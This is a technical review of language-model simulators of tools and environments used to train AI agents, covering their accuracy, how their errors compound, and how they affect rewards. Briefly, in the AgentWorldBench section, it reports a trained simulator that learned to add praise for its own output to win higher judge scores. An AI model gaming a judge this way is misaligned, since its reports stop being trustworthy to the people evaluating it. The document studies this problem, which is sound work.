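Simia, the system in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, uses OpenAI's o4-mini as the simulator. For customer-service tasks, the prompt contains the company's policy, the conversation so far, a reference conversation, and an instruction to reuse any related result from the reference or otherwise generate a reasonable one. With the same prompt, the model also writes the customer's next message and decides when the conversation should end, so it simulates both the tools and the user.

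In one example, an agent looks up an airline customer whose record does not appear in the reference conversation. The simulator infers what it can from the policy and her reservation, then fills the remaining fields with plausible data. Its reply includes an email address, a date of birth and a membership level. An invented date of birth is probably harmless, but an invented membership level could determine what the agent may do for her if the airline's rules depend on it.

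Simia's prompt for office tasks lists the valid actions, the open application and the agent's earlier actions. It also has a slot for a written copy of the task's "testbed data", the files and records the task starts from. The paper's main claim, however, is that language models can simulate an environment without such data.

*CM2* limits how much the language model has to invent by starting from recorded dialogues. If the agent's call exactly matches a recorded one, the environment replays the recorded reply. Otherwise a language model writes one, using the tool's specification and example calls from the dialogue. The model's instructions forbid hints, explanations and advice on fixing errors. Simia's developers, by contrast, present detailed error messages as an advantage. In one of their examples, the real office environment returns a fixed failure message, while the simulator explains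 that a meeting overlaps with a lunch break. The explanation helps the agent correct itself, but the real tool will not provide it.

None of these systems has a database, so an earlier change can affect a later reply only through text in the simulator's prompt.

| Simulator | What its prompt adds to the tool description and the call | Where a record of earlier changes can survive |
|---|---|---|
| StableToolBench | Up to five real example calls | Nowhere, though the server repeats saved replies |
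| Simia, customer service | Policy, reference conversation, conversation so far | The conversation |
| Simia, office tasks | Starting data, open application, earlier actions | The list of earlier actions |
| *CM2* | Example calls and replies from the dialogue | The examples, if they include the change |
| SynthAgent | Calls and replies from all attempts at the task | The shared list |

Suppose Dana's agent looks up her balance, cancels the lamp and looks up the balance again. Simia's simulator has the cancellation in its prompt, so it can return the correct new balance of $50. StableToolBench's server would return the saved $10, because the two lookups have the same arguments. Reusing saved results matters little for calls that only fetch public information from the service StableToolBench was built to imitate, but it makes the method unsuitable for a shop.

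SynthAgent, the system of Lyu and colleagues, has the opposite weakness. Its simulator uses a list of past calls to stay consistent, but the list covers all 16 rollouts of a task without marking which rollout each entry came from. If an agent in one rollout has cancelled the lamp order, the simulator may tell an agent in another rollout that the order is already cancelled. The list averages 30 entries after training, which is short enough to fit in the prompt. Lyu and colleagues say the list makes training much more stable, but none of their experiments tests this by removing it.

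### Training a model to imitate tools

Simia, CM2 and SynthAgent use general-purpose models that must infer a tool's behaviour from the prompt. A developer can instead train a model to simulate tools, and the result depends on where its training examples come from.

In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained MirrorAPI, a model with 7 billion parameters, to simulate real APIs. To collect training data, they had language models describe situations in which someone might use an API and write suitable calls, which they sent to the live API. After filtering, and after adding some synthetic examples modelled on the real ones, they had 95,872 calls and replies from 7,500 APIs. They kept about 10,000 failed calls with missing or wrong arguments so that the simulator would learn to return errors. For about 44,000 of the examples, OpenAI's o1-preview also wrote an explanation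 of how the API might have produced its reply. They trained MirrorAPI on both the plain examples and the explained ones.

The table compares MirrorAPI with two prompted models. It uses BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many short word sequences a reply shares with the real one.

| Test calls | MirrorAPI | o1-preview | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| APIs from the training data | 74–86 | 12–16 | 10–15 |
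| New APIs, successful calls | 36 | 19 | 13 |
| New APIs, failed calls | 90 | 8 | 11 |

Training clearly helps most on familiar APIs, where the model has seen other replies in the same format. For successful calls to new APIs, the gap is much smaller on a second measure, which compares meaning more than wording. MirrorAPI scores 70 on it and GPT-4o scores 63. A judge that rated how well these replies followed the documentation and the request preferred o1-preview's. But on failed calls, MirrorAPI did best on every measure. The prompted models probably often wrote a successful reply where the real API had returned an error, which is the same leniency that let Dana's agent cancel order 4417.

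Guo and colleagues also ran agents on 158 requests in three environments. The agents succeeded about as often with MirrorAPI as with the real APIs, but much less often with GPT-4o as the simulator. A poor simulator can therefore make an agent look worse as well as better.

MirrorAPI's input contains only the documentation and the current request, not the earlier calls. It can learn what a balance lookup looks like, but it can't account for the refund Dana has just received, and more examples of the same kind would not fix this. The data also makes the APIs look more consistent with their documentation than they are, because the filtering removed real replies that contradicted it.

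*GTM* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, the Generalist Tool Model, to simulate more than 20,000 tools in 300 fields, from finance to robotics. A language model invented many of the tools, and the rest came from existing collections of tool descriptions. A language model also wrote the example calls and replies, and model-based checks rejected examples with contradictory arguments or replies that did not fit the call. Some examples are conversations in which a call depends on earlier turns, so GTM, unlike MirrorAPI, is trained to use that context.

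Ren and colleagues report that GTM is much faster than real tools and produces output of comparable quality. But no real tool produced its training examples, so they can teach it only to imitate what another language model generates as a sensible reply. This limit also applies to the examples of errors, which include calls with arguments that are missing, unnecessary, of the wrong type or unsuitable in meaning. A call with order number 4417 has none of these faults, and only the shop's records could show that the order does not exist.

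### Scoring a rollout when no tool has run

A fabricated reply can mislead the agent in all of these systems. How much it can also mislead the scorer depends on what evidence the scorer uses.

Simia's scorer is the most exposed to the simulator's errors. After simulating the rollout, o4-mini reads the transcript under a different prompt and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The judge has less information than the simulator had, since the reward prompts contain neither the reference conversation nor the starting data. If the simulator wrongly confirms that order 4417 is cancelled, the judge can detect the mistake only if the correct number appears elsewhere in the transcript. The office prompt warns the judge not to trust the agent's claim that it has finished the task, but does not give a similar warning about the tools' replies. Using one model for both jobs may add to the risk, because o4-mini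 is likely to find its own simulated replies plausible.

Some errors count as failures regardless of the simulated replies. In customer-service tasks, the judge must give 0 if the agent breaks the company's policy or writes a malformed call. Both errors are usually visible in the agent's own text, so a confirmation invented by the simulator should not excuse them. After this training, the agents improved on executable tests, though only slightly on tau2-bench.

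*CM2* replaces the overall verdict with a checklist. It starts from a public collection of 310,000 tool-use dialogues, all written by language models. Rules and a strict GPT-5 filter cut these to 30,000, and 8,000 of the more complex dialogues are used for reinforcement learning. For every turn, GPT-5 writes yes-or-no questions about what a good agent would do, such as suggest cheaper options when a van exceeds the customer's $500 target. Each question has a passing condition, examples of failure, a weight and a pointer to the part of the dialogue it is based on.

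A smaller model answers these questions during training. If $r_{t,c}$ is 1 when the agent satisfies item $c$ in turn $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_{t,c}$ is the item's weight, the reward for a rollout of $L$ turns is

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{c} w_{t,c}\,r_{t,c}.$$

The weights within a turn add up to 1, so $R$ lies between 0 and 1. The agent earns credit for some items only if it has already met their prerequisites.

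A checklist for Dana's request might give 0.5 for calling the cancellation tool with order 4471, 0.2 for getting a confirmation and 0.3 for telling Dana about the refund. If the agent cancels order 4417 instead and the simulator returns a false confirmation, the agent could still earn 0.5 from the last two items. It would lose the 0.5 for the first item, which depends only on the agent's own call. A rollout with the right number would earn 1, so training would still favour the correct call. If every item concerned the confirmation or the final message, the two rollouts would score the same.

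Fabrication can also lower a good agent's reward. If the agent words a search differently from the recorded agent, the exact match fails and the simulator may invent a price that differs from the one in the checklist. The instructions for writing checklists are meant to prevent this by having GPT-5 decide how much variation to accept.

The user's messages in CM2 are also recorded. If the agent satisfies all the compulsory items, the environment sends the next user message from the original dialogue. If it fails one, the rollout ends. The user therefore never contradicts the original dialogue, but an agent that asks an unexpected question may get an answer to a different question.

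### Rubrics for invented tasks

Lyu and colleagues invent the tasks as well as the tools, so they cannot start from a recorded dialogue. They give a large open model, Qwen3-235B, a short description of a person. The model writes a task that person might need done, outlines the steps, and then designs a few tools for those steps. The same model attempts the task four times, and a language model compares the attempts with the outline to extract subgoals. If the attempts leave out too many steps, the pipeline discards the task.

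The resulting rubric has three parts: subgoals to reach, questions to ask the user, and actions to avoid. With $S$ as the fraction of subgoals reached and $Q$ as the fraction of required exchanges with the user, the reward is

$$R = F \cdot \frac{S + Q}{2},$$

where $F$ is 0 if the agent did anything forbidden and 1 otherwise. A judge, Qwen3-30B, reads the rollout and decides all three.

In one task, the agent has to make a weekly newsletter for an elderly person who prefers speaking to typing. It must confirm that a recording lasts at most 90 seconds before transcribing it. The rubric lists seven subgoals, including transcribing the message, finding a quotation and describing a photograph. The simulated user supplies web addresses for an 85-second recording and a picture. Neither file needs to exist, because the tools are simulated too. The transcriber returns a memory of planting marigolds,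 and the image tool describes a sunny garden, which fits the words "marigolds-with-grandchild" in the picture's address.

The invented transcript and description can satisfy two of the subgoals, and nothing in the environment could show that they are wrong. They cannot satisfy the rule about the recording's length, because that depends on whether the agent asked first. An invented error could also stop a capable agent from reaching a subgoal. The reward is therefore best for teaching the agent to choose suitable tools, gather missing details and respect limits. It is a weak test of whether the agent notices false tool output.

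Lyu and colleagues call these rewards "execution-grounded" because the subgoals come from attempts at the task as well as from an outline. But the tools in those attempts were also simulated, with no code to run, so the rewards are grounded only in the simulation.

In ZeroSearch, Sun and colleagues check the agent's answer against a known answer, so invented text does not enter the final comparison. A false document can lead the agent to answer wrongly and lose reward, but it cannot change which answer counts as correct, whereas an invented confirmation in Simia can.

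Checking the agent's final answer against a known one does not verify the searches that led to it. Since the simulated search engine also sees the known answer, it can return a helpful document in response to a poor query. The agent then earns the full reward for a search that would have found nothing on the real web. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, agents using the simulated engine start with lower training rewards than those using a real one and eventually overtake them. Their higher rewards could come from better searching, more helpful documents or both.

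### What checklists and rubrics taught

CM2's developers tested their agents on tau2-bench, ToolSandbox and the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests tool calling. These environments run code, so an agent cannot score well just by fitting its training simulator. The developers first trained the agent, a model with 8 billion parameters, to imitate 8,000 dialogues. They then used another 8,000 dialogues to compare further imitation with reinforcement learning with checklists.

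| Model | tau2-bench | BFCL multi-turn | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first 8,000 dialogues | 18.6 | 19.4 | 56.2 |
| After more imitation | 18.4 | 26.8 | 55.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 26.8 | 36.5 | 68.2 |
| The model used as simulator and judge | 32.0 | 34.3 | 65.2 |

Reinforcement learning scored 8 to 13 points higher than further imitation on each test. On two of the three, the agent also outscored the larger model that had simulated its tools and judged its work, so the judge's own ability did not limit the agent's. *CM2* attributes the weaker result on tau2-bench to conversations that can run to 200 turns, compared with a limit of 30 in training.

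Another experiment used a stronger starting model and 5,000 synthetic dialogues with tau2-bench's airline and retail tools. The model's average score rose from 32.0 to 41.4, while training the model to imitate the same dialogues raised it only to 32.8. The score for telecom, which the dialogues did not cover, rose from 22.4 to 37.0.

These comparisons support reinforcement learning over imitation, but they do not show how much of the gain comes from the checklist. CM2 did not train an agent on the same dialogues with a single overall verdict as the reward, or train one with executed tools.

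*CM2* tested where in the rollout to assign the reward. The agent improved fastest at first when each step had its own advantage, but training later collapsed. Using one advantage for the whole rollout was slower but remained stable. *CM2* explains this by the noise in simulated replies and judgements. Rewarding every step feeds each random error into the update separately, while adding up the rewards over a whole rollout lets some of the errors cancel out. Larger groups helped for a similar reason, and the final version compares 48 rollouts of each task. Averaging reduces only random errors, so a larger group doesn't help if the simulator accepts the same wrong order number every time.

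SynthAgent's agents with 8 and 14 billion parameters averaged 42.9 and 46.3 on tau2-bench and the same part of BFCL. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, without SynthAgent training, averaged 36.0. Qwen3-235B, which generated the training tasks, scored 49.7. Lyu and colleagues then removed parts of the training to see which ones had helped the smaller agent.

| Training | Airline | Telecom | Retail | BFCL multi-turn |
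|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 8.8 | 32.5 | 28.1 |
| Maths and search tasks only | 22.0 | 26.1 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| With tool tasks that give full instructions | 22.0 | 28.9 | 35.3 | 39.1 |
| With tool tasks that hide details | 34.5 | 38.2 | 57.2 | 42.6 |

The third row is the most informative about simulated tools. In that setup, the agent practised with simulated tools, but its instructions contained everything it needed, so it had no reason to question the user. It did hardly better than an agent trained only on maths and search, and worse in retail. The large gains appeared when the agent had to ask the simulated user for missing details, and they were largest on tau2-bench, where a simulated customer also holds back information. Much of what SynthAgent taught may therefore be how to hold a conversation, with the simulated tools mainly giving the agent a way to act on the user's answers.

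This would also help explain why a better simulator made no difference. Lyu and colleagues trained agents on 5,000 tasks with Qwen3-235B as the tool simulator and again with the much smaller Qwen3-30B, and the larger simulator brought no improvement. They conclude that simulating a tool is a simple matter of formatting and matching. Alternatively, the rubric may give no credit for the extra accuracy. If any transcript satisfies the subgoal, a more realistic one cannot earn a higher reward.

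In their other tests, rubrics based on two attempts by the large model worked about as well as those based on four, while 15,000 tasks clearly worked better than 5,000. The judge's scores also became more consistent as training progressed. This may reflect changes in the agent more than in the judge, since a rollout that plainly succeeds is easier to score consistently.

### The cost of a model call at every step

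Live services are a poor standard for judging how efficient a simulator is, because they can be slow and limit the number of queries. Ren and colleagues give the example of a web search service that takes 2 to 3 seconds per query and allows 100 queries a minute. At that limit, a million searches would take about a week. A small simulator on the developer's own hardware has no such limit and can answer many calls at once, but the developer still pays for the computing time of every reply.

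SynthAgent uses about 25,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, to create each task, or roughly 380 million for all 15,096. Training then goes through the tasks twice, with 16 rollouts per task each time, so the judge scores about 480,000 rollouts. If rollouts average 13.4 exchanges, as they do after training, the simulators write about 6.5 million replies. Lyu and colleagues limit the computation by running an open model that uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time.

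CM2 uses a model of the same size, but its judge runs after every step. Writing the checklists costs about $0.10 per dialogue, or $800 for 8,000 dialogues. That is a small part of the total expense, because the reinforcement learning runs on 64 processors for 680 hours, or about 43,500 processor-hours.

The cost per reply also depends on how much the simulator has to remember. If each step adds $k$ tokens to the transcript and the simulator rereads all of it every time, it reads

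$$k + 2k + \dots + nk = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens over $n$ steps. With 500 tokens per step, a rollout of 20 steps produces a transcript of 10,000 tokens, but the simulator reads 105,000. Software that reuses earlier computation can reduce the work. Leaving out the history reduces it further, at the price of a simulator that cannot tell that Dana's order has been cancelled. A database stores that fact in one row.

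Most of the cost of code comes at the start. Agent World Model's environments cost less than $0.60 each in model calls to build, and after that each tool call only runs a short program. If a simulated reply cost a tenth of a cent, the code would become cheaper after about 600 calls. A single pass through ten tasks, with 16 rollouts per task and 13 calls per rollout, would take more than 2,000 calls, so the code would pay for itself during the first pass.

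This estimate leaves out the work of finding and fixing bugs, which most of those environments still had. It also assumes that many tasks share the same tools. SynthAgent gives each task its own set of about four tools and uses that set for about 430 exchanges over all of training, counting those with the user, so there would be less use to justify writing the tools as code. Simulation saves the most when there are many tools and each is used little, or when nobody can write the program at all, as with open web search.

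## How accurately do language models reproduce what a tool would do?

Simulating a tool saves money, but this is worthwhile only if the simulated replies are close enough to the real ones. When a working program exists, researchers can measure this directly by giving the same call to the language model and the program and comparing the results. Simulation is most useful for tools that nobody has written, which these tests can't cover.

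In an early test, *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 the complete state of a text game, its rules and the player's action. When the state should have changed, GPT-4 predicted the new state correctly at most 59.9% of the time. It got up to 77.1% of an action's direct effects right, such as a tap turning on, but at most 49.7% of the changes that followed, such as a cup in the sink filling with water. On the five games GPT-4 handled worst, four of the researchers did the task themselves and averaged 80%, against 49% for GPT-4.

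GPT-4 is outdated, and training improves these predictions. *RLVR-World* (2025) used reinforcement learning on the same games, with a right-or-wrong reward. Accuracy was 34.7 percentage points higher than with imitation training when the state stayed the same, but only 8.9 points higher when it changed. Changes of state are still harder to predict in newer tests, which use the kind of software that agents call.

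### One call, with the code and the state supplied

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) takes its test cases from EnvScaler, the collection of executable environments by Song and colleagues. An agent called the tools while a program recorded the state before and after each call. Liu and colleagues then chose 400 of these calls from 167 environments.

For each call, the model receives the state beforehand, the call itself and the tool's source code. It writes the tool's reply, $\hat{o}$, and a list of changes to the state, $\hat{\Delta}$. Each entry adds, modifies or deletes something at a named place. A program applies the list to the old state $s$ and compares the result with the true new state $s'$. This gives two scores:

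$$\text{Feedback Match} = \mathbb{1}[\hat{o} = o], \qquad \text{Config Match} = \mathbb{1}[\text{Apply}(s, \hat{\Delta}) = s'].$$

The first is 1 only if the reply exactly matches the real reply $o$, and the second is 1 only if the whole new state is correct. Getting one field out of five wrong therefore gives the same score as getting all five wrong.

These conditions are easier than those in Simia, CM2 and SynthAgent, where the simulators get no source code and must also infer what the earlier calls did. Liu and colleagues deliberately removed the need to infer the effects of earlier calls so they could test how well models predict a single step.

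Of the 400 calls, 100 change nothing, either because they only read data or because they fail. All seven models tested left the state unchanged in 99% to 100% of these, but they got the new state right in only 10% to 23% of the 300 calls that do change something. The near-perfect figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a program that always answered "no change" would score 100% on the 100 calls that change nothing and 25% overall, compared with 32.5% to 42.3% overall for the seven models.

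The table shows how the state score varies with the number of recorded changes. The third column comes from a larger set Liu and colleagues made later, with 100 calls for each number of changes. The last column shows the scores of a small model they trained as a simulator.

| Changes to the state | Seven models, original set | Seven models, larger set | Trained simulator, original set |
|---|---|---|---|
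| 0 | 99–100% | 98–100% | 99% |
| 1 | 36–72% | 53–81% | 80% |
| 2 | 8–28% | 22–39% | 36% |
| 3 | 24–36% | 0–30% | 44% |
| 4 | 6–30% | 11–19% | 40% |
| 5 | 0–4% | 1–6% | 2% |
| 6 | 0–8% | 3–9% | 8% |
| 7–12 | 4–28% | 0–24% | 12% |

The drop that Liu and colleagues call a "state-change cliff" does not happen at one particular number of changes. In the original set, most models did worse with two changes than with three, and several recovered at seven. The recovery comes from repetitive updates. Blocking a holiday flat for ten days makes ten changes, but a model can fill them in by counting through the dates, whereas each of the five changes made by verifying a login code needs separate reasoning.

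The average of 10% to 23% also depends on which calls are chosen. Two-thirds of the state-changing calls in the original set make three to six changes. In the training data that Liu and colleagues assembled to mirror the source environments, nearly half make only one or two. A simulator for a simple shop would probably do better than the average, though even Dana's cancellation makes two changes, one to the order and one to her balance.

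Many of the mistakes are omissions. Returning a piece of equipment changes four fields and adds a log entry, and most models left out the entry. Among failures with at least three changes, when the changes included newly created items, the models missed such items in 68% to 79% of cases. GPT-4's trouble with the cup in the sink is similar, since both involve consequences not stated in the call.

Other mistakes were too strict rather than too lenient. The models had been given the tool's rules but rejected valid calls for invented reasons. One call submits three wildlife observations, which the real tool accepts, but four models rejected all three. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed that the observations were duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart, and the other three models called ordinary latitudes such as 38.75 invalid. In another case, the state in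 the prompt listed a task as "in progress", but DeepSeek-V3.2 refused to complete it, saying it was "already completed".

### A correct reply with a wrong state behind it

A tool's reply often reports only the main result, while its code updates several fields, so a model can produce the reply without working out the updates. For example, a model simulating Dana's cancellation could correctly return "Order 4471 cancelled and refunded" without adding $40 to her balance.

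For the login code, six of the seven models returned exactly the right reply, but none got all five state changes right. On state-changing calls in general, GLM-5, the model with the most accurate replies, matched 82% of replies but only 21% of states. So at least 60% of those calls had a correct reply and a wrong state.

Liu and colleagues report that, for four of the models, the reply was correct in 50% to 64% of the state failures with three or more changes. The share may be higher, because their breakdown by number of changes gives 58% to 90% for these models at three to six changes, apart from one figure of 23%.

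The effect of the error depends on how the simulator stores its state. If a language model updates a real database, the refund stays missing, and a later lookup can correctly return the stored balance of $10 even though that balance is wrong. If the transcript is the only record, the model has to work out the balance again when the agent asks for it, and may get it right or wrong. In both cases the agent sees no sign of the error when it occurs, and the scorer may not either.

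### How much of the failure comes from the test?

Some of these states were impossible to predict. For example, verifying the login code writes the current time into a record, and the model has no clock. One model found all five places that needed changing but gave a time 34 seconds later than the real one, so it scored 0. An agent would probably never notice the difference, and a developer could prevent the error by putting the time in the prompt.

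Clock-dependent values like this occur in 23% to 28% of the state failures with three or more changes, according to the breakdown for six of the models. Even if all those failures had been successes, the six models would have got only 30% to 42% of these calls right. This calculation overstates the clock's effect, because many of those failures contained other errors too.

Exact matching also distorts the reply score. When a call failed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often returned the bare error message without the structure that the real tool wraps around it. Its replies matched for only 15% of failed calls, but it got the state right for all of them. Liu and colleagues suggest that such a model may be safer as a simulator because its mistakes are easier to spot. But to spot a mismatch, a developer needs the real reply, which isn't available when the simulator is replacing the tool.

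The main results also come from models answering without extended reasoning. With reasoning switched on, the seven models got 19% to 25% of the changed states right. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 10% to 19%, and the others barely changed. Extended reasoning alone does not appear to solve the problem, at least for these models and this prompt.

Liu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on the task, using 6,230 calls from other environments that included failed calls, reads and changes. It scored 45.3% overall on predicting the state, higher than any of the seven much larger models. It outperformed them only on calls that made one to four changes, and on calls that made five it was right 2% of the time. It was right on about 27% of all the state-changing calls in the original set.

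A version trained only on calls that change the state predicted changes slightly better than the one trained on a mixture of calls, but it got none of the replies to the other calls right. It had learned to report success, even for calls that should have returned an error.

Liu and colleagues also replaced several large models in EnvScaler's production process with the small simulator. The number of environments that passed the quality filter rose from 191 to 204, and the cost fell by more than 90%. They acknowledge that the test is partly circular, because the filter resembles the simulator's training data. A higher pass rate also does not show that the additional environments are good.

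### Forty calls in a row

A simulator used to train agents has to answer many calls in a row, relying on its own earlier replies. *CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) tests a similar ability. It is meant to measure whether coding agents can foresee the effects of changing a running service, but it also shows how well a model keeps track of the service's state.

Each of its 255 scenarios uses one of six small Python services, such as a bank ledger, a shopping cart or a file system. The model sees the code and a history of calls with their replies. The scenario then changes something, usually a single element of the code but in some scenarios a stored value or the clock. The model has to predict the replies to 40 further calls, one at a time. Zhang runs the service to get the correct replies and counts a prediction as correct only if it matches exactly.

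Running the same calls without the change reproduces 76% of the correct replies, so a model could score well by ignoring the change. The main score therefore covers only the 2,476 replies that the change alters. In one scenario, a service that limits requests starts to reject requests of size 1. Call 8 has size 1, so it now fails. Call 9 has size 3 and succeeds either way, but the running total it reports is 3 instead of 4 because call 8 no longer counts. To predict the reply to call 9 correctly, the model must account for the failure of call 8.

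Zhang tested four models with three versions of the prompt.

| Earlier calls in the prompt | Altered replies predicted correctly | All replies predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The last 20, with the correct replies | 54–62% | 62–75% |
| Only those from before the change | 23–29% | 30–40% |
| The last 20, with the model's own predictions after the change | 25–33% | 30–58% |

The last row is the closest to a simulated tool, and its scores on the altered replies are about half those in the first row. Correct replies help so much because they keep restating the facts. For example, if the previous reply gives the right balance, the model only needs to add or subtract one amount. The middle row is harder to interpret because it hides calls that may have changed the state, so some of its answers may be impossible to work out.

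When their own earlier predictions were in the prompt, the models typically made their first mistake on the second or third call. At most 9.8% of scenarios were still free of errors after ten calls. Only DeepSeek V4-Flash ever got all 40 replies right, in three of the 255 scenarios (1.2%).

The models were better at predicting whether a call would succeed than what it would return. With the last version of the prompt, they predicted success or failure correctly 69% to 88% of the time. This is a modest achievement, because always guessing the most common status so far would have been right 77% of the time.

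Zhang also ran scenarios in which the change affects none of the replies. Even with the correct earlier replies in the prompt, the two models tested got more than a fifth of their predictions wrong, so they predicted effects that didn't exist as well as missing real ones.

CTE-Bench is harder than most simulation in some respects. It changes the environment's code halfway through, which rarely happens in training, and it provides only the last 20 calls, while a simulator can often read the whole transcript. The scenarios are also unevenly spread across services, with 105 of the 255 using the one that limits requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also lost points because about one in seven of its replies was not in a readable format.

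Reasoning helped more here than in EnvSimBench. It raised DeepSeek V4-Flash's score on altered replies from 62% to 81% when the prompt contained the correct earlier replies, and from 25% to 35% when it contained only the calls made before the change. Zhang did not report the same comparison for a model working from its own predictions, which would be the most relevant case for simulated tools.

### What a small error rate does to a long rollout

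If a simulator answers each call correctly with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, the chance that a rollout of $n$ calls contains no error is $p^n$. With 95% accuracy and 20 calls,

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36,$$

so only 36% of rollouts would be free of simulator errors.

| Accuracy per call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 20 calls | 40 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
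| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 1.5% |

Wang, Todd and colleagues made the same calculation for GPT-4's 59.9% accuracy and found that less than 1% of ten-step games would be free of errors. A simulator would need to get about 99.5% of calls right for 90% of 20-call rollouts to be free of errors.

However, the formula can overestimate how many rollouts contain errors, because errors are not independent. They cluster in difficult tools and tasks, so more of the easy rollouts have none. In CTE-Bench, DeepSeek V4-Flash got 67% of its first ten replies right when it worked from its own predictions. If errors were independent, 1.8% of scenarios would still be perfect after ten calls, but 9.8% were. Seven scenarios were still perfect after 20 calls and three after 40, which would be almost impossible if every call carried the same risk of error.

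The formula can also be too optimistic. Later calls may depend on more earlier changes, so a simulator that is right 95% of the time at the start may become less accurate during the rollout, even before it makes a mistake. One mistake can then cause others. If the simulator drops Dana's refund on the fifth call, every later balance may be $40 too low, and a payment that should succeed may fail. These later errors don't change the share of rollouts that are error-free, but they add wrong replies to the rest. At 95% accuracy, independent errors would average one wrong reply per 20-call rollout, whereas a single dropped refund can produce several. DeepSeek V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 67% over the first ten calls to 54% over the last 20.

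The sum also gives every error equal weight, although a wrong order status can determine the outcome of a whole task and a wrong temperature for Seattle may not matter. The number of errors in a rollout is therefore a poor measure of the harm they do unless we also know which calls they affect.

### Comparing whole replies with real ones

Exact matching is impractical for a web page or a long terminal log because even a good prediction will differ somewhere from the real output. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen Team, introduces AgentWorldBench, which uses a judge to score predictions instead. The benchmark contains 2,170 steps from agents working in real environments. For each step, the model being tested reads the real history so far, including the agent's latest action, and predicts what the environment returned.

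The judge, GPT-5.2, rates each prediction against the real output for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. The score is the average of these ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100. It measures resemblance to the real output, so a score of 60 does not mean that 60% of the predictions were correct.

| Domain | What the model predicts | Best score of any model |
|---|---|---|
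| Desktop computer | A text description of the screen | 70.2 |
| Tool calls | The tool's reply | 70.1 |
| Software engineering | The result of reading, editing or running code | 68.5 |
| Android phone | A text description of the screen | 61.7 |
| Terminal | The output of typed commands | 59.2 |
| Web browsing | A text description of the page | 54.7 |
| Search | Search results and page contents | 37.8 |

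Search scores lowest because the prompt contains little of what determines the answer. When an agent copies a file in a terminal, the earlier commands and the rules of the operating system largely fix the output. A search engine's output depends on what people have published, which keeps changing, so the model has to reproduce the relevant pages from its training or fabricate them. The judge's instructions for search also prioritize factual accuracy, and a prediction that contradicts the reference answer gets no credit for it, however realistic it looks.

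The low score means that a simulator is an unreliable source of facts about the world, but search can still be worth simulating. An agent can practise searching and reading with ZeroSearch's invented documents, even though they would match the real results for the same query poorly.

Having the real output makes judging much easier. The Qwen Team compared three judges from different companies. They disagreed about how high the scores should be but ranked the simulators in nearly the same order, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the scores.

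The Qwen Team's own simulator had the highest overall score, 58.7, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 58.3. It was trained on millions of recorded interactions and then with reinforcement learning, which raised the larger version's score by 4 points and the smaller version's by almost 9. Its narrow lead may come partly from the scoring, because most of its training reward came from a judge using the same five criteria. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that the simulator learned to add praise for its own output to its replies, such as a remark that every field was correct. The developers countered this with stricter judging and some rewards computed by code.

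### When is a different reply still a fair one?

AgentWorldBench's judge applies different standards to different parts of a reply. The contents of a file the agent has just written and the result of a calculation must match exactly. Details that existed before the agent started, such as the precise version of an installed program, need only be plausible and in the right format. The same applies to timestamps and process IDs, which must also fall in a sensible range. Under these rules, the model that missed the login time by 34 seconds would probably have passed.

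A simulator can be useful for training without matching the real tool's output exactly. Suppose an agent looks up a customer's order and the simulator returns a blue lamp, when the real shop's system would have returned a green one. The agent can learn just as much from either result. If it looks up an order that does not exist, "No such order" works as well as "Order not found", unless the agent has to recognise the exact wording later.

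The simulator is free to invent a fact only until that fact is settled. Once its output describes the lamp as blue, the lamp must stay blue, and once it has confirmed a $40 refund, a $10 balance must become $50. A lenient standard is dangerous here because "$10" looks as plausible as "$50" and differs from it by one digit. Facts that determine the right action, such as the airline customer's membership level in Simia's example, need the same care.

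All three of the Qwen Team's judges rated the simulators highest on format and consistency and lowest on factual accuracy. This supports Tang and colleagues' argument that a simulator can be useful without matching the real world.

The consistency scores probably overstate the simulators' accuracy. The judge reads only the visible reply, and Liu and colleagues found that correct replies often come with a wrong state. AgentWorldBench also starts each new step from the real history, so errors that would have surfaced in later calls never appear. CTE-Bench lets errors carry forward, but it requires exact replies and so rejects even reasonable invented details. A fairer test would have the simulator produce every reply in a rollout, accept any reasonable invented detail the first time it appears, and require later replies to be consistent with it.

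## How do a simulator's mistakes change what the agent is rewarded for?

A simulator's mistake does harm when it changes which rollouts earn more reward than others. An invented temperature for Seattle, for example, does no harm if every rollout still earns the correct reward. A wrong reply can change the rewards because the scorer treats the reply as correct, because the simulator also writes the records that the scorer checks, or because the reply misleads the agent and an accurate scorer then grades the result.

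### From a wrong reply to a wrong reward

When a judge grades a transcript, much of the evidence comes from the simulator. In the prompts from *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, one criterion for Simia's customer-service judge is whether the agent handled the tools' responses correctly. It doesn't cover whether the responses themselves were right. If the simulator wrongly confirms that an order is cancelled and the agent tells the customer so, the agent still meets this criterion.

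Simia's prompt for office tasks tells the simulator to reject any action with the wrong application, the wrong name or a missing parameter, and to simulate a realistic result for any other action. A simulated cancellation tool with the same instructions could accept a call to cancel order 4417 because the call has the right form.

*SWE-World* (2026) lets simulator errors affect the reward even more directly. It trains programming agents using a language model that predicts test results, instead of running the tests that would normally decide whether the code works. The prediction serves as the reward, so the agent gets the wrong reward whenever the model predicts incorrectly.

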